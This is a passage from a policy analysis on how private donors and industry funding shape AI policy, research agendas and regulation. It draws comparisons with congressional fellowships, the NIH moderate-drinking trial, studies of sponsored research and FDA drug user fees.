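Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's interests affected who was available. In August 2022 it described the fellowship as considering candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it promised "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the statement about shared interest from its own description, and Zwetsloot said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Even without screening, a fellowship known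 for that interest would attract people who share it.

The main legal basis for these arrangements is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend people to federal agencies while still paying them. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars people on such loans from working on specific matters that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. A fellow could break this rule by helping to award a contract to her employer, but she could help write a general AI policy that her employer's donor had wanted for years, because the donor's opinions are not a financial interest. Fellows in Congress come under the House's and Senate's own ethics rules, which also let outside programmes pay them.

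Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO wanted a stricter standard, under which congressional fellows would not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which their backers might gain. The rule would be simple to apply to Horizon, but it would rule out most of the work offices want an AI fellow to do. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Disclosure would be easier to adopt and would let constituents judge the arrangement themselves.

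Zwetsloot's defence was that offices lack expertise and need it "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". He hoped Congress would one day have enough permanent specialists to make fellowships unnecessary. The lack of expertise is a strong argument for having fellows, because a senator without a specialist on her staff would probably learn about AI from company lobbyists. It does less to justify paying them with private money, since Congress could easily have covered the $3 million for the first group from its own budget.

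The offices also described a smaller role for the fellows than critics feared. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom it later hired, worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science. Supervision limits what a fellow can decide alone, but a busy senior aide may still rely on the only person in the office who understands the subject.

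Older programmes tend to divide influence among more funders. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and many scientific societies each pay for their own fellow. These societies work in different fields and probably want different things from Congress. Horizon's first group had one main funder, Open Philanthropy, which was well known for its concern about advanced AI. But older programmes can also take money from funders with narrow interests. In late 2023 Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had helped to pay for AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Those companies had a direct commercial stake in AI legislation, which Open Philanthropy itself did not.

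*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he later became chief of staff. It also described a similar arrangement for other staff there. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, which gave him a financial interest as well as a policy one.

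The 1970 act doesn't require private money. Matheny used it in the Biden White House to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET, and Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes documents showing that the government repaid Georgetown every month. Buchanan worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner acknowledged that his ties did not show that a donor had dictated his views. Anthropic's support for the controls years later is not evidence of this either, since many people in both parties wanted them for national security reasons.

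### What section 303 would require

In July 2024 Cruz asked four agencies, including the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, about people they had brought in under the 1970 act to carry out Biden's order. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he argued agencies would have had to recruit "temporary—but influential—AI staff" from outside to finish the work in time. Cruz also complained that agencies don't have to report these staff loans to the government's central personnel office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024).

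The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Young and Maria Cantwell, addresses the same complaint in Section 303. As introduced, the bill defines a "temporary fellow" as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. It would also write NIST's testing centre into law.

Before a fellow started AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to sign a certificate that the fellow would perform no "inherently governmental" functions, meaning work that only a government employee should do. The agency would have 30 days to send a copy to the White House budget office and to senior members of four congressional committees. Every year the agency's inspector general would check how many fellows it used, who paid them, what they did, and whether they and the agency had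 followed the rules. The same committees would receive the results.

These audits would be a clear improvement, because Congress has no central list to consult. The certificate would do less, because under existing law, giving advice or recommendations to officials does not normally count as an inherently governmental function. A fellow could therefore draft a testing guideline, argue for including one risk and leaving out another, and hand it to a federal employee to approve. A fellow would be most likely to influence an agenda in this way, and section 303 would allow it.

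The rules would also miss several of the cases described above. They apply only to agencies, so they would not cover fellows in Senate offices, including any who work for the bill's sponsors. They apply only to work under the act, which would have excluded RAND's help with Biden's order. Some people who join an agency under the 1970 act receive a temporary federal appointment, so the definition might exclude them as employees. But it would probably cover the guest researchers whom NIST's testing centre hopes to recruit.

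The audit would have to name whoever pays a fellow. For a Horizon fellow, an auditor could comply by naming Horizon without mentioning its donor Open Philanthropy. Requiring each paying organisation to list its largest donors would close this gap with little extra work. The bill also does not require anyone to publish the audits, so a journalist might still have to use freedom-of-information law to see them.

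### Company money and criticism from the right

Technology companies' money is harder to trace through think tanks, because American nonprofits generally don't have to disclose their donors' names. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, gets much of its support from companies but also takes public money. In February 2024 it received grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, partly to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The forum has advised NIST on labelling AI-generated content.

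Cruz objected to the group's politics, including its support for state laws against AI bias. The group's corporate supporters would have to obey those laws, but its support for them does not prove that it is independent, just as RAND's support for licensing did not prove that it served OpenAI. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer a mild law to a strict one, and a group it supports can help to write the mild version. A researcher could test this by comparing the group's proposals with the companies' own lobbying.

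The Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats towards the political centre, has defended the building of data centres and argued for lighter AI regulation. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that the institute's previously undisclosed board includes Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to data centres, so Coxe would benefit if the institute's position prevailed. She may have joined because the institute already held that position, but the public could have asked sooner whether she influenced it if Searchlight had published the names of its board.

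In 2023 the best-known critics of Open Philanthropy's network were researchers who worried about bias and corporate power. By 2026 activists on the right were making a similar complaint about the groups that test AI models. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a self-reinforcing cycle: AI companies commission evaluations, evaluators publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The paper compared this cycle with the growth of groups that campaigned against disinformation on social media, which the foundation regards as a censorship industry.

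The foundation's strongest point is that investors in AI companies also support organisations that assess those companies. Coefficient Giving's main donors do both. But the argument depends on the evaluators exaggerating, and the most alarming incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, did happen. The foundation also criticised METR's chief executive for favouring open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound.

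The foundation complains that more than half of RAND's money comes from the federal government. This is reassuring to anyone worried about private donors, since RAND could lose Coefficient's gifts and keep most of its income. But people who fear that officials will use AI safety to control speech see federal funding as the main danger. More public funding would therefore satisfy Raji's side of the argument and alarm the foundation's, while fuller disclosure of donors would give both sides something they want.

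Donors to evaluators will matter more if governments make outside testing compulsory. The foundation was responding to proposals to place independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies. An evaluator has limited power if all it can do is publish a critical report, but it is doing part of a regulator's job if a company needs its approval to release a model. If METR or RAND took on that role while philanthropists still paid for the testing, donors would be funding a public function without any of the rules that cover gifts to a government agency.

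## What studies of sponsored research show about agendas

The public has seen few of the emails that might show whether Open Philanthropy's gifts affected RAND's work on Biden's executive order. Sponsorship in medicine is better documented. Journalists and academics have obtained thousands of pages of correspondence between alcohol companies and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which let those companies pay for most of a trial of moderate drinking. Other researchers have compared thousands of sponsored studies with independent ones. Much of this work is about whether sponsors get the answers they want, and less is about whether they affect which questions scientists study.

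### How alcohol companies came to fund a trial of drinking

Many studies have found that moderate drinkers have less heart disease than people who don't drink. This may be partly because some non-drinkers gave up alcohol after falling ill. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of NIH, wanted to run a randomised trial, costing about $100 million, to find out whether moderate drinking itself lowers the risk. Researchers would recruit 7,800 people aged 50 or over at high risk of heart disease, ask half to have one drink a day and the other half to abstain, and follow them for six years on average.

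Lorraine Gunzerath, a retired adviser at the institute, said in The New York Times' *A Study Examines Alcohol’s Benefits. The Industry Is Funding It* that an agency meant to prevent alcoholism could never spend so much on research into "a possible good use of alcohol". So it had to "make a business case to the industry". By her account, the trial would not have happened without the companies, which makes it a case of steering.

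Accounts differ on who made the first approach. Gunzerath took credit for the idea, and a liquor trade group said the institute had approached it in 2013. But Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, concluded from the emails that two university researchers had contacted the drinks company Diageo first. In late 2013 and early 2014, the institute paid for scientists to travel to meetings with beer and liquor executives. Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard, who later led the trial, presented the plan with a colleague from Yale. On one slide, they called it a unique opportunity "to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

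Mitchell and colleagues list 14 aspects of the design that the companies discussed, including whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate any bad results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. Before anyone had enrolled, a researcher reassured the executives that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

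In early 2015 the institute formally asked to raise private money through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which collects gifts for NIH. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard committed $67.7 million, and the institute planned to add $20 million of public money, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018).

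The New York Times revealed the meetings in March 2018, a few weeks after recruitment began. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its $15 million share in June, as Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*. NIH ended the trial the same month. By then the trial had cost $4 million in public money and $11.8 million in private money and had enrolled only 105 people, according to Outsourcing-Pharma and Healio (2018).

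### What the review found

A working group of NIH's outside advisers examined the emails and the design. It concluded that the staff's early and frequent contact with the industry cast doubt on whether the planning was impartial, and that their dealings with Mukamal had effectively steered the grant to him (NIH 2018).

As designed, the trial could also "show benefits while missing harms", in the working group's words. Reviewers thought it had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly, and its main outcome left out heart failure. The researchers also excluded people with a history of addiction, who include some of those most likely to come to harm, but no ethical trial could ask them to drink every day. The researchers have stood by the integrity of their decisions.

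The question was reasonable. The European Research Council, a public funder, is now paying for a trial in Spain that will randomly assign more than 10,000 drinkers to stop or to continue in moderation for four years, as *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes. A sponsor can put a worthwhile question on a public body's agenda and still do harm by influencing who studies it and how.

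### Why the foundation was not a firewall

Each of the rules failed, although they had looked strict. George Koob, the institute's director, had called the foundation a "firewall" that kept donors from interfering. He said he did not know about the meetings, most of which took place before he took over in January 2014.

| Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|
| The companies gave their money to the foundation, not to the institute | They had already met the institute's staff and discussed the trial with its scientists |
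| Institute staff agreed not to contact donors to raise money or tell them who had won the grant | The staff had held the fundraising meetings before they signed, so the executives already knew Mukamal |
| Scientists normally compete for NIH grants | The institute's request for private funding named Mukamal, and the eventual project leaders had commented on the call for applications as staff wrote it |
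| A joint committee of NIH and the foundation examined requests for private money | Its form did not ask how often staff had met the donors beforehand |
| The trial appeared in a public registry | The entry named only the institute as sponsor; the companies' names were on the foundation's website |

Several of the institute's staff also hid key facts from colleagues and the foundation, according to the working group's report, quoted by MDedge. The review cleared the foundation of responsibility, The Washington Times (2018) reported, and NIH found no fault with its agreement. The foundation could follow its rules and still fail to protect the trial, because the rules covered the money and any later contact. Before those rules applied, the companies had already heard what the trial would test, who would probably run it and what its leaders expected to find.

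NIH changed its procedures in December 2018. Its form now asks staff about earlier contacts with donors. Outside scientists may not write calls for applications, and NIH must make the final decisions about a trial's design. NIH also began recording partnerships its institutes refused, so that a donor could not quietly take the same offer to another institute. Most of these steps depend on staff reporting their contacts honestly.

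The case applies most directly to the proposed NIST foundation, if an AI developer paid it for a benchmark that would rate the developer's own models. It applies less well to Britain's Alignment Project, which spread its money over 60 grants and published its questions first. But it weakens the argument that OpenAI's gift came too late to affect that project's questions. The alcohol companies had been discussing their trial for more than a year before the institute formally asked for money, so the date of a gift is weak evidence of when a donor's influence began. The first emails between OpenAI and AISI about the project would be better evidence.

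### The research on alcohol advertising

The same institute may also have stopped funding research on a subject that the industry disliked. Begley and Joseph (2018) found in *New alcohol advertising research stopped with NIH branch director’s arrival* that the institute funded at least seven studies of alcohol advertising by outside scientists in the decade before Koob became director, and none in the four years after. A spokesman denied that the institute's priorities had changed and said that preventing alcohol misuse was still a research priority.

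The count alone is weak evidence. Seven grants in ten years implies about three in the next four, and if grants arrive at random, four years without one would occur about one time in twenty. An email from Koob is stronger evidence. Months after taking over, he promised an official at the Distilled Spirits Council that the institute would not fund research of this kind, according to The Scientist's *NIH Turned Down Investigators Who Provoked Ire from Alcohol Industry*. NIH's working group noticed a fall in some policy-relevant research but considered it normal for an institute's portfolio to change over time. Mitchell and colleagues thought that conclusion needed further investigation, and the email supports their view.

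Mitchell and McCambridge (2023), in *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, analysed 4,784 pages of emails from 2013 to 2020. They identified 43 staff who dealt with 15 companies and industry groups on subjects other than the trial, or discussed those dealings internally. When an author let one of the institute's leaders choose a new title for an international report on harmful drinking, the leader asked a Diageo representative, "Any thoughts?" A leader also put Diageo in touch with staff at the National Academies who were interested in having the company sponsor a forum on violence.

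These favours grew out of working relationships and didn't need a grant agreement. The institute's leaders often started the conversations themselves. NIST's testing centre has to maintain similar relationships, because the government has made it the industry's main point of contact. Its emails with developers would therefore be worth reading even if no company ever gave it money, particularly any about tests it considered and then dropped.

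### Sponsors and the answers they get

NIH stopped the alcohol trial before it produced a result, so nobody can say whether the sponsors would have got the result they wanted. The best evidence on whether sponsorship affects results comes from research on drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

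Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in 100 manufacturers' studies would. Manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers had less confidence in this figure. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

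Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the usual measures of sound method and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so these measures did not explain the difference. One likely explanation is that companies influence the results by choosing comparisons they expect to win. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview, which found that most of the industry-funded trials it examined compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial may be conducted honestly, but it can't show whether a rival's drug is better.

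Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that have done well in smaller ones, so those drugs should succeed fairly often.

Newer data support the same conclusion. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both percentages are high partly because the sample consists of highly cited trials, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works. The gap between the two groups is more informative, although companies may seek partners for their riskier projects, which could explain some of the difference.

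Research on alcohol itself is more mixed. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol on cardiovascular disease?*, checked long-term studies from an earlier review for possible industry funding. They compared six outcomes and found a difference only for stroke. Studies with possible industry funding found that drinkers had a 12 percent lower risk of stroke, while the others found a 7 percent higher risk, which could have been due to chance. For heart disease, funding made no detectable difference.

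That is evidence against a general claim that alcohol money buys results, but it doesn't prove that the results on heart disease were right. Studies that use genetic differences in how much people drink, whose results are less easily distorted by drinkers' other habits, have found less benefit or none. The older studies, both sponsored and independent, may all have made the same mistake, and comparing the two groups can't reveal an error they share.

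The drug figures do not provide an estimate of bias in AI testing, because drug companies usually run or pay for their own trials, whereas taxpayers fund AISI's and NIST's tests. The figures apply better when a developer hires an outside evaluator to test its model and has some say in which tests to run. They also suggest that an evaluator who publishes good methods and open software, as AISI does, can rule out careless testing but could still choose tests that favor a particular result.

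### Sponsors and the questions they choose

Medical Xpress' *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of studies on how industry affects research agendas. They found only 36 articles across all fields, fewer than half as many as the Cochrane reviewers had for results alone. Theirs was a scoping review, which maps the evidence without combining it into a single effect, so it has no figure equivalent to the Cochrane review's 1.27.

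Nineteen of the 36 articles compared the topics of research with different sponsors and found that industry preferred subjects that could lead to something it could sell. Food companies, for example, funded more work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets. In ten other articles, researchers described their own experience in surveys and interviews. Those with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers' views on whether industry should shape agendas mostly matched their willingness to take its money.

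The remaining seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and they are the best evidence of corporate intent. Companies set up research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then promoted those agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with outsiders.

Comparisons of topics are weaker evidence of steering. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri's group also studied projects funded by food companies and found that about 40 percent concerned physical activity and 10 percent highly processed foods. The companies may have funded exercise scientists who would have done the same work anyway, although the pattern looks like an attempt to blame obesity on laziness. The percentages also mean little without knowing how often independent researchers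 study exercise. Only two organisations, Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars, disclosed enough detail for the analysis, according to Medical Xpress, so the results for less open companies might have been different.

Outsiders rarely get internal company documents. American lawsuits in the 1990s led to the publication of more than 70 million pages from tobacco companies, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, an interview study of alcohol researchers who took industry money early in their careers. Few comparable documents exist for the alcohol industry, and AI companies have never faced disclosure on that scale.

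Of the findings on health research, sponsors' preference for studying things that can be sold probably applies best to AI. A developer benefits when outsiders find better ways to make its models reliable, but not from a study of whether a hospital should use them. The Alignment Project's call fits that pattern, though AISI wrote it. The comparisons of topics are much less informative about a foundation that sells nothing.

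### The price of a change of subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how easily money can move scientists to new subjects, using data on NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for particular topics. The calls varied in how much they offered and in how close they were to each scientist's earlier work, so Myers could use which calls scientists pursued to estimate how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

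A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30 percent, Myers explained in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). That is more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Scientists responded much more to funding calls that resembled their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

This suggests that a donor will usually find it cheaper to fund researchers who already work on a topic than to persuade others to switch to it. The average Alignment Project grant was at most £450,000, too little to get an established scientist to change topic much if Myers' estimate holds for AI. Most of the winners had probably already been doing similar work. The estimate also helps to explain why Open Philanthropy's programme with the National Science Foundation paid for so many projects on robots and vehicles.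 The awards averaged about $1 million, and engineers could win one by describing their existing work in the programme's terms.

But AI researchers can probably change subjects more easily than biologists, who may need new equipment, animals or years of samples. A student choosing a first topic has little to give up, so fellowships and courses may affect a field more per dollar than grants to professors. A testing institute can also change its agenda by hiring different people rather than persuading its current staff. Myers' figure measures how much individual scientists resist changing topics, and an institute's resistance may be much lower.

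Targeted money is not necessarily wasteful. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity might more than make up for the extra cost. If the same is true in AI, a donor with a good question could get better research by earmarking its money than by letting researchers choose the topic.

### Nonprofits that agree with their donors

Money can also affect which policies a nonprofit speaks about. When an American agency drafts a rule, anyone may send comments, and officials often give weight to a charity that seems to have no stake. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from companies' foundations to nonprofits. They found three patterns:

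1. Soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
2. Its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did.
3. When recent grantees had commented as well, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

The timing in the first pattern makes this better evidence of steering than most studies of topics. If companies merely gave to nonprofits that already agreed with them, the nonprofits should have been about as likely to comment before the grant as after it. Selection could still play a part, since a company that expects an important rule may give to a group that was about to comment anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Bertrand and colleagues (2018) also ruled out that the comments used similar words to express opposite views.

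The third pattern is the most worrying for a public body, but also the hardest to interpret. Officials may have mistaken comments from several groups representing one interest for independent agreement. Or they may have accepted an argument because it was good, which would also have attracted more supporters. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers as calling such grants "virtually undetectable by private citizens and civil servants" who lack detailed records.

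This study applies fairly directly to AI advice. NIST's testing centre asked for public comments on its draft guide to measuring uplift, and both developers and nonprofits with AI-related funding have reason to reply. A researcher could compare each nonprofit's comments with those of its donors, before and after a gift. A foundation such as Coefficient Giving might not send comments, but its published grant descriptions could serve as a rough substitute.

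### Donors with nothing to sell

Nearly all these data concern companies. A researcher can guess what a brewer wants a study to find, but a philanthropist with a view about the future of AI may want a safety test to be run and be equally pleased with a reassuring or an alarming result. This makes a donor's effect on findings harder to measure. It also means that donors would probably have the most influence on which questions researchers study, and there is the least evidence about that kind of influence.

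Corporate foundations fall somewhere between companies and independent philanthropies. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the foundations of large American companies gave for political reasons. One of its three tests was whether they gave more to charities in a congressman's district once he joined a committee that mattered to the company. The paper estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate giving may be politically motivated, which is two and a half times the companies' annual donations through political action committees. It found no sign of a political motive in most of the giving. The result is relevant to the OpenAI Foundation and to the fund that Anthropic plans to own, but it reveals little about donors who don't run a company.

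For independent donors the evidence is mostly historical. In the 1950s American public agencies avoided research on contraception for political reasons. Katharine McCormick, who had married into a farm machinery fortune, gave about $2 million to develop the contraceptive pill, which regulators approved for birth control in 1960. Her money clearly steered research toward a neglected subject. But newly funded work on such a subject can also receive weak scrutiny. Investigators ran the largest early trials of the pill in Puerto Rico with high doses of hormones and told the women little about the risks.

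The Rockefeller Foundation's support for what became molecular biology is harder to judge. From the 1930s Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences programme, paid for biologists to use the tools of physics and chemistry, and he helped to popularise the field's name. Historians still disagree about how much the foundation influenced the field. Robert Kohler has stressed how actively Weaver managed it, while Pnina Abir-Am has questioned how much credit the foundation deserves. Decades of archival work haven't settled whether the foundation redirected research or chose work already heading that way, so answering the same question for AI safety is unlikely to be quick.

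The World Health Organization's earmarked gifts came mostly from governments, so its budget does not isolate the effect of philanthropy either.

When funders with different interests later pay for work on a subject that a donor opened, that is partial evidence that the subject deserved attention. The pill easily meets this standard, and so does the question of moderate drinking, which the European Research Council now funds without the brewers. Tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons appear to meet it too, since Britain and the United States both spend public money on them. But Coefficient paid for courses that trained some of AISI's staff, and for fellows in the congressional offices that wrote AI laws, so public spending on its favourite subjects is not fully independent evidence that it chose them well. Spending by a government that employed none of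 those people would be more convincing.

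## Industry money under fixed rules in drug review and air pollution research

Drug companies generally have to pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a new drug. Congress introduced these user fees in 1992. Vehicle makers voluntarily help fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston that has studied the harm from air pollution since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust emissions from their vehicles, also funds it. In both cases, written rules limit what companies get for their money, and both arrangements have lasted long enough for researchers and politicians to test those rules.

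### How the FDA sets and collects its fees

Before 1992 the FDA had too few reviewers and a backlog of overdue applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991. Companies lost sales while they waited, and people with AIDS campaigned for faster access to new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet targets for review times.

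Each year the FDA calculates how much it needs to raise in fees. According to its *Five-Year Financial Plan*, it starts from the previous year's base and adds money for inflation, new staff and any lasting increase in workload. A fifth of the total comes from fees on new applications, and the rest from an annual fee on approved products.

FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) puts the fee revenue target for the 2025 financial year at $1.479 billion. The agency divided a fifth of the target, $296 million, among the equivalent of about 69 full-price applications it expected, and charged about $4.3 million for each. It divided the other $1.183 billion among 2,929 products, at $403,889 each. An application that needs no new clinical data costs half the full price. The full price for 2027 is $4.6 million, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY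 2027 user fee rates*.

Some applications are free, including a small company's first and many of those for rare-disease drugs. In 2025 these exceptions covered about 43 percent of applications, counting a half-price application as half. The revenue target stays the same, so each exception raises the fee for everyone else.

A company owes the fee when it submits the application, before the FDA has decided anything. The agency pools the money, so a company doesn't pay the particular people who review its drug. Payment also doesn't guarantee approval. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 68 percent of the standard applications filed in 2024, according to its own figures.

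In 1993 fees covered 7 percent of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs. By 2025 they covered 77 percent of the $1.76 billion cost, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. These percentages don't include the FDA's other work.

BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, argues that the fees "do not substitute for Congressional appropriations". The law partly supports this, because the FDA may collect fees only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, and the agency spent $399 million. The rule stopped Congress from withdrawing its money as the fees came in, but most of the growth in funding since then has come from the companies.

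A company cannot punish the FDA for rejecting its drug by withholding next year's fees, because it would still owe them on its other products. The industry as a whole has more leverage because Congress has to renew the fees every five years. The current authority ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. At the end of the 2025 financial year, the agency had only about eleven and a half weeks of fee money in reserve. After a late renewal in 2022, officials pleaded with companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

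### What companies negotiate at each renewal

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry, which sets out what the agency will do with the money. The letter contains performance goals, and Congress has the final say (Holland & Knight, 2026). The current letter includes 42 goals for timely review and more than 250 other commitments, such as new kinds of meetings and public workshops. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of formally accepting them for review, and 90 percent of priority applications within six months.

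These goals set a date for the agency to decide, whether or not it approves the drug. The agency is not legally required to meet them, but officials who miss too many will have to explain why to the companies at the next negotiation.

The law gives the public a smaller role. The FDA must hold a public meeting before negotiations begin, consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly during the negotiations, and publish minutes of its sessions with industry within 30 days. Afterwards it must publish the draft and hold another public meeting. This process is far more open than the talks that preceded the Alignment Project's gifts, since nobody has published records of those talks.

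But the FDA consults patient groups, while it negotiates with companies. In March 2026, ten agency officials went through draft wording with seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Amgen, Bayer and Vertex (minutes, FDA, 2026). According to other minutes from early 2026, FDA officials presented draft passages and industry representatives proposed revisions. In May, the agency held a half-hour meeting with patient and consumer groups to confirm that the negotiations were over (FDA, 2026).

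The FDA told the public meeting in 2025 that its fee discussions with industry involved "no discussion of policy". That claim was hard to maintain once the Trump administration wanted the fees to discourage companies from testing drugs abroad. *PDUFA VIII* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that these "America First" incentives were one of two major issues in the talks. The government had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in people overseas. By April the industry appeared to have replaced it with a $2 million discount for doing those tests in the US, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Neither Congress nor the public had seen a draft by then.

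The early agreements also affected which parts of the FDA's work grew. For the first ten years, the agency could use the fees to review drugs before approval but not to monitor drugs already on sale. The third agreement, which began in 2002, allowed limited spending on safety after approval. The fourth allowed more in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Companies had more reason to pay for faster decisions than for a search for side effects. The early restriction is the clearest sign that the fees influenced the agency's agenda, even though no company could buy an approval.

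### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who studies government at Harvard, tested whether the speed targets affected safety. In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, he, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the timing of new drug approvals from 1950 to 2004. Once the targets existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before each deadline. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the deadlines sped up approval but "might lead to unintended consequences with regard to drug safety".

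The three researchers then looked at drugs submitted since 1993 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
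| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If companies eventually withdrew one in 100 of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about five in 100 of those approved just before a deadline. The ranges are wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal. Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the agency, and two colleagues published it that summer in the same journal as the study. They said that some of the study's data were wrong and that they found no significant link in the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by its conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis in the American Journal of Political Science,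 which again linked approvals just before a deadline with later safety problems. They suggested that the deadlines might cut short the final stage of deliberation.

An independent group found a smaller effect. In a 2017 paper in JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an official safety alert. Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as other products. But products approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews.

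This second result suggests that a quick review isn't dangerous in itself. Reviewers can approve a drug early if its benefits are clear and its side effects mild. Drugs still under review near a deadline are more likely to be difficult cases, and some would have caused trouble however long the review took. None of these studies could assign drugs to deadlines at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of rushing a decision from the effect of the case being difficult.

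Agencies also rush when no fee agreement is involved. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. A regulator funded entirely by public money could therefore rush approvals too. The American fees matter because the companies help to choose the deadlines and pay for the staff who must meet them.

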